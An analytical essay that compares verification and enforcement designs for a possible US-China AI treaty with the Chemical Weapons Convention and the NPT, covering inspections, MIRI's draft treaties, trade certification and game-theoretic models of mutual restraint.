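Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) imagines a fairly modest AI treaty between the United States and China that would require developers to declare every training run above a certain size. National law would oblige laboratories, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and request managed access if something looked wrong. The structure is very close to the CWC's, with each government answering for its own companies.

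Inspectors checking such a declaration would count the chips in a data centre, read the logs of what ran on them, and look for unexplained gaps. They would not need a copy of the model. But if the treaty also limited what models can do, inspectors would have to test the model, and if it banned some kinds of research, they would have to read code and interview engineers.

Each step takes inspectors closer to what the company most needs to protect, including the model's weights, its training data and the methods that make training cheaper. Customers' data may be stored on the same machines. The risk also differs from the one at the ink company, where a stolen recipe would help a rival make better ink, because someone who copied a dangerous model's weights would have the model itself. Wasil and colleagues accept that governments may be justified in keeping such information from inspectors.

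Managed access, in its chemical form, would not solve this. A chemical company can log off its computers to protect unrelated secrets while inspectors still see the reaction vessels, but in an AI company nearly all the evidence is on the computers. Five days' warning would also undermine an AI inspection much more, because a developer could move the weights to another country and delete the logs without leaving physical residue for inspectors to sample. Inspectors checking vehicles at the gates would not detect a transfer over a fibre-optic cable.

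The blinded analyser is a more promising model. Its AI equivalent would be hardware that uses cryptography to prove how much computing a chip did, or that a run stayed within its declared limits, without revealing the code or data. Daley thinks such chips could help, but warns that better analysis of the records would also let the other side infer more secrets. Both governments would also have to trust the hardware, and the proofs would not cover undeclared chips.

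AI companies have some of the chemical companies' reasons to cooperate. A treaty could bar members from selling advanced chips to countries outside it, and because so few firms make these chips, the ban would hurt more than the CWC's trade ban. It would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Reputation is another reason to cooperate, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have already called for international cooperation.

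But training powerful models is these companies' main business, and the inspections would concentrate on a handful of firms that are racing one another, so each firm should expect visits more often than once every 32 years. The 1987 treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles may be a closer precedent. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. Hercules was a defence contractor, though, used to serving the government and working under military secrecy.

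### The Uppsala study

The Votkinsk example comes from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026. The paper compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

International organisations supplied the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9% of those in bilateral ones, which is consistent with 18 of 38 and 3 of 61. In bilateral treaties, the two sides nearly always inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, because hundreds of countries cannot easily organise visits to one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss. However, the percentages reflect negotiators' choices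 and are not evidence that international inspectors catch more cheating, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use them.

Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. The study's examples are the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities of the network that detects nuclear tests. All 10 clauses protecting states' own satellites and other surveillance from interference were in bilateral treaties, as were all 7 bans on concealment. A multilateral AI treaty with such clauses would be new.

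The study proposes a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry, but with a technical design closer to that of the test-ban network. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing patterns and data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and follow up anomalies. Some computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without a state having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't issue challenges when the suspect has a powerful protector.

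Automatic triggers would deal with two of Asada's explanations, since nobody could retaliate against an accuser and no government would have to reveal its sources. But a fruitless search could still make a guilty state look innocent. The triggers might also go off constantly, because a data centre can draw a lot of power whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The organisation would need good information from inside before it could set a sensible trigger. The IAEA's method, in which staff examine an inconsistency and ask about it before they travel, seems safer to start with.

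The study lists three ways in which AI differs from older arms control, including pay and the speed of change. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years. AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, so inspection methods would need constant revision.

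The last difference is dual use. According to the study, sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The claim about sarin is nearly true. The CWC puts it on Schedule 1, and each country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection. But Schedule 1 also includes saxitoxin, a poison that many countries use in medical diagnosis, so the claim doesn't hold for the whole list.

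But sarin is a finished weapon, and a cluster of chips is more like a factory. Its chemical counterpart is a plant that can make many products, or an ingredient such as phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical that can be used to make pesticides or nerve agents. OPCW inspectors nearly always deal with plants and ingredients like these. Only 28 of the 5,072 sites open to inspection at the end of 2024 were Schedule 1 facilities. Members reported trading about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023.

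So the CWC has far more experience of dual use than the study's example suggests. The main difficulty is testing AI models. A laboratory can establish whether a sample contains sarin. A tester can show that a model is able to write working malware by getting it to do so, but if the model doesn't, the tester may have failed to find the right prompt.

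## Would the leading AI states join, and what happens if one cheats?

Inspectors can only work in countries that have agreed to let them in. The NPT and the CWC each won that agreement, but on quite different terms for the strongest states.

### Two bargains

The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states open only the sites they choose to inspection. The other parties gave up the bomb and accepted full safeguards in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. The CWC applies the same rules to all its parties and puts pressure on outsiders by limiting chemical trade with them.

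Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare several ways to govern powerful AI. In one, which they call "NPT+", a small club of states would keep the most advanced systems, stop them from spreading, agree on how to use them, and compensate everyone else. They think this is the most feasible option because the United States and China would both be in the club, and neither would have to accept intrusive inspections. Cheating would also matter less, since the tenth country to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

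The AI models that pose the danger are also the ones companies want to sell. A country can run reactors without having nuclear weapons, but a country without frontier AI lacks the commercial product too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest letting outsiders use the models over the internet without receiving the weights. But the supplier could cut off access at any time, so countries that relied on American or Chinese models might still want their own.

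NPT+ would also leave the two leaders free to race each other. The NPT survived the same problem because additional warheads were of little use once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a first strike, and the two agreed to limit them. If a better model always brings a further advantage, the club's members will keep taking risks to get it. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that non-proliferation would not be enough in that case.

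Their second option, "verifiable limits", would bind the leading states too, as the CWC does. But they find no clear example of great powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The CWC is on their list of treaties and binds the great powers, so it fits this finding only if chemical weapons had a substitute. They argue that biological weapons had one in the hydrogen bomb, since British analysts in the Cold War thought biological weapons would add negligible deterrence to it. The same argument applies to chemical weapons. The United States and Russia gave up nerve gas while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads, and their chemical companies went on selling nearly everything they had sold before. Neither the United States nor China has anything comparable to fall back on if it gives up more advanced AI. This counts against the CWC as a political model even if its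 inspections work perfectly.

The third option is an international monopoly, the idea behind the Baruch Plan and the "island" laboratory. The American Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which led to the Baruch Plan, argued that inspections alone could never make rivals feel secure, and so recommended a monopoly. A monopoly would make inspection easier, because inspectors would only need to check that no state had a large cluster of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the facility could be built somewhere vulnerable, so that if one great power captured it, any other could destroy it. They think it is too soon to say which of the three options would work best.

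### Trade as the reason to join

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license any developer training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP and any data centre with more than 1,000 specialised chips. MIRI would ban training altogether at the same 10^24 FLOP threshold. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries chips.

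Aviation already works roughly like this. A UN agency audits each country's aviation regulator, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. National regulators deal with the companies, as they do under the CWC. A similar arrangement for AI would give foreign officials fewer chances to learn a laboratory's secrets.

To keep their certificates, countries could also be required to write the trade bans into their own laws. Punishing a cheat usually takes effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, governments would punish cheats by default and would have to make an effort not to. The CWC's trade rules, by contrast, do not automatically cut off a member that breaks the treaty.

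The scheme would probably work best on countries that need access to foreign markets. Trager and colleagues admit that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow and the scheme could collapse. They also limit it to civilian AI, so a model that an army or intelligence agency built for itself would be exempt. The CWC does cover armies, which were the main reason for creating it.

China is the hardest case for trade pressure. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives reasons to doubt the threat. Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more from China than from the United States, and supply chains shifted to get around American tariffs. China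 also controls about 70% of the world's rare earth supply and has already restricted exports.

### Iran, Syria and Russia

Wasil describes three cases that show how much both agencies depend on governments to act on a violation. The situation in all three has changed since that account appeared in November 2024.

Iran began a secret nuclear programme, which Iranian dissidents exposed in 2002. IAEA inspectors confirmed that it had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. These led to a deal, which took effect in 2016, under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States pulled out in 2018 although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, so verified compliance was not enough to keep a great power in the agreement.

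When Wasil wrote, other countries were still trying to rescue the deal. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, roughly ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and a second American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026.

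So the punishment made cheating harder to detect. Bombing a data centre could do the same, because the country attacked would have a strong reason to hide its remaining chips and expel the inspectors who had been counting them.

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the attacks continued, and OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several of them. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, blocked anything tougher.

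Rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW back, and in 2025 its teams began visiting sites that the old government had never declared. The inspectors had therefore established who used the weapons but had not found everything Syria kept. Their findings did not stop the attacks, and they gained fuller access only after the government changed.

In May 2024 the American government concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions. Wasil notes that the OPCW had not officially investigated these allegations. The OPCW has since tested samples from the front at Ukraine's request and confirmed that they contained CS, a tear gas that the CWC bans as a method of warfare, but those missions had no mandate to identify who had used it.

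Russia is still a member of the OPCW, although Wasil writes that it "lost its seat on the OPCW". It lost its seat on the Executive Council in an ordinary election in November 2023, about six months before the American finding. Article VIII of the CWC also rules out removing a member, contrary to what Wasil says. The most that the other members can do is suspend a country's rights.

The United States and China have the same veto as Russia, so referring a case to the Security Council would fail against either of the countries an AI treaty most needs to restrain.

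### Who decides on an inspection?

MIRI has published two draft treaties with very different answers to this question. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. It sets up an agency with the same three bodies as the OPCW, which are a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that the conference elects. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

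The November 2025 version starts with the United States and China, which make up the whole council and decide by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement later, though MIRI says the council might always consist of these two.

| | CWC | MIRI's earlier draft | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | 41 elected states | 5 permanent and 10 elected states | United States and China |
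| When a challenge inspection goes ahead | Unless 31 members vote to stop it | If a majority approves | If both approve |
| Can the accused state stop it alone? | No | No | Yes, if it is one of the two |

Even the earlier draft makes inspections harder to get than the CWC does. Under the CWC, an accuser needs 11 of the 41 members not to vote against the inspection, whereas under the draft it would need 8 of 15 to vote in favour. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, which gives it another chance to delay. But the council could order an inspection based on the agency's own analysis, without waiting for a government to make an accusation.

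The later draft has political advantages. Neither the United States nor China would have to let a group of smaller states send inspectors into its most secret data centres, and two countries can negotiate faster than a hundred. But if the United States suspected China of hiding a training run, China could refuse an inspection. The other members would have no vote, even though the danger, according to the draft, threatens everyone.

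Requiring both countries to agree works much better for training than for inspections. In the November version, a developer needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to train a model above the monitoring threshold. If the inspectors disagree, the model isn't trained, which is the safe outcome, but a disagreement between the two governments over an inspection leaves possible cheating unchecked. A better draft might keep the double approval for training and let either country order an inspection on its own, with an annual limit to prevent harassment. The earlier draft already has an annual limit of 20 inspections per country.

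The November version partly makes up for this by committing both countries to watch each other with their own intelligence services. Both drafts also allow "protective actions" if sanctions and other measures fail. A member may then sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including a country that never signed. Under the earlier draft, members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Under the later draft, the council reviews whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but if it decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding against its own strike.

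This threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and a promise not to retaliate would be very hard to rely on. Although the ban applies equally to every state, as in the CWC, enforcement would fall mainly on weaker ones, as in the NPT.

Leaving would also be hard. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and the earlier one requires a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The United States would lose much of its AI industry by leaving. This rule makes a country less likely to build superintelligence after withdrawing, but it also gives governments a strong reason not to sign.

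### Would restraint pay?

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China backed multilateral oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. It expects each country to reduce risks for its own reasons and sees talks as a way for each to learn what the other is doing about safety.

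The United States and China have at least been talking. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, rather than racing, is rational for both the US and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that independent auditors could check the constraints. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single encounter between the two countries. In Root's model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), compare AI to a stag hunt, a game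 in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Cooperating is the best choice for any hunter who expects the others to cooperate.

The disagreement is largely about how much a country would gain by racing while its rival held back. Suppose, for illustration, that each country values mutual restraint at 4, a race at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own system, the game is a stag hunt. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4*p* and racing 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Each country needs some reassurance that its rival will hold back, but neither would gain by cheating if the rival did.

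If racing alone is worth 5, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise alone is worthless. Inspections can change this. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early, after which both countries race. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*, which is less than the 4 from complying once *q* is above one-third. Even an inspectorate that missed more than half of all violations could therefore make cheating worse than complying. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes a related argument for a pact that relies on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust.

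But this assumes that the honest country can catch up after discovering the violation. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving very advanced AI might give the cheating country such a large lead that nobody could retaliate. Detection would then help only if it came early, and the hidden cluster that could finish a banned run in 12 days would leave very little time.

Whether the United States and China would join also depends on the current gap between them in AI. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that Americans who think a slowdown would let China win overestimate China's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States can slow down without losing to China, but China has more reason to reject any limit that preserves the American lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries to agree on limits most easily before one gets far ahead,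 when neither knows who would win.

MIRI would start with much smaller steps. The two governments would jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure lines between officials, warn each other of major training runs, and test verification methods together. The first step has some precedent. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings points out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, because each had decided that the policy was in its own interest. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each country would be giving up something it wanted.
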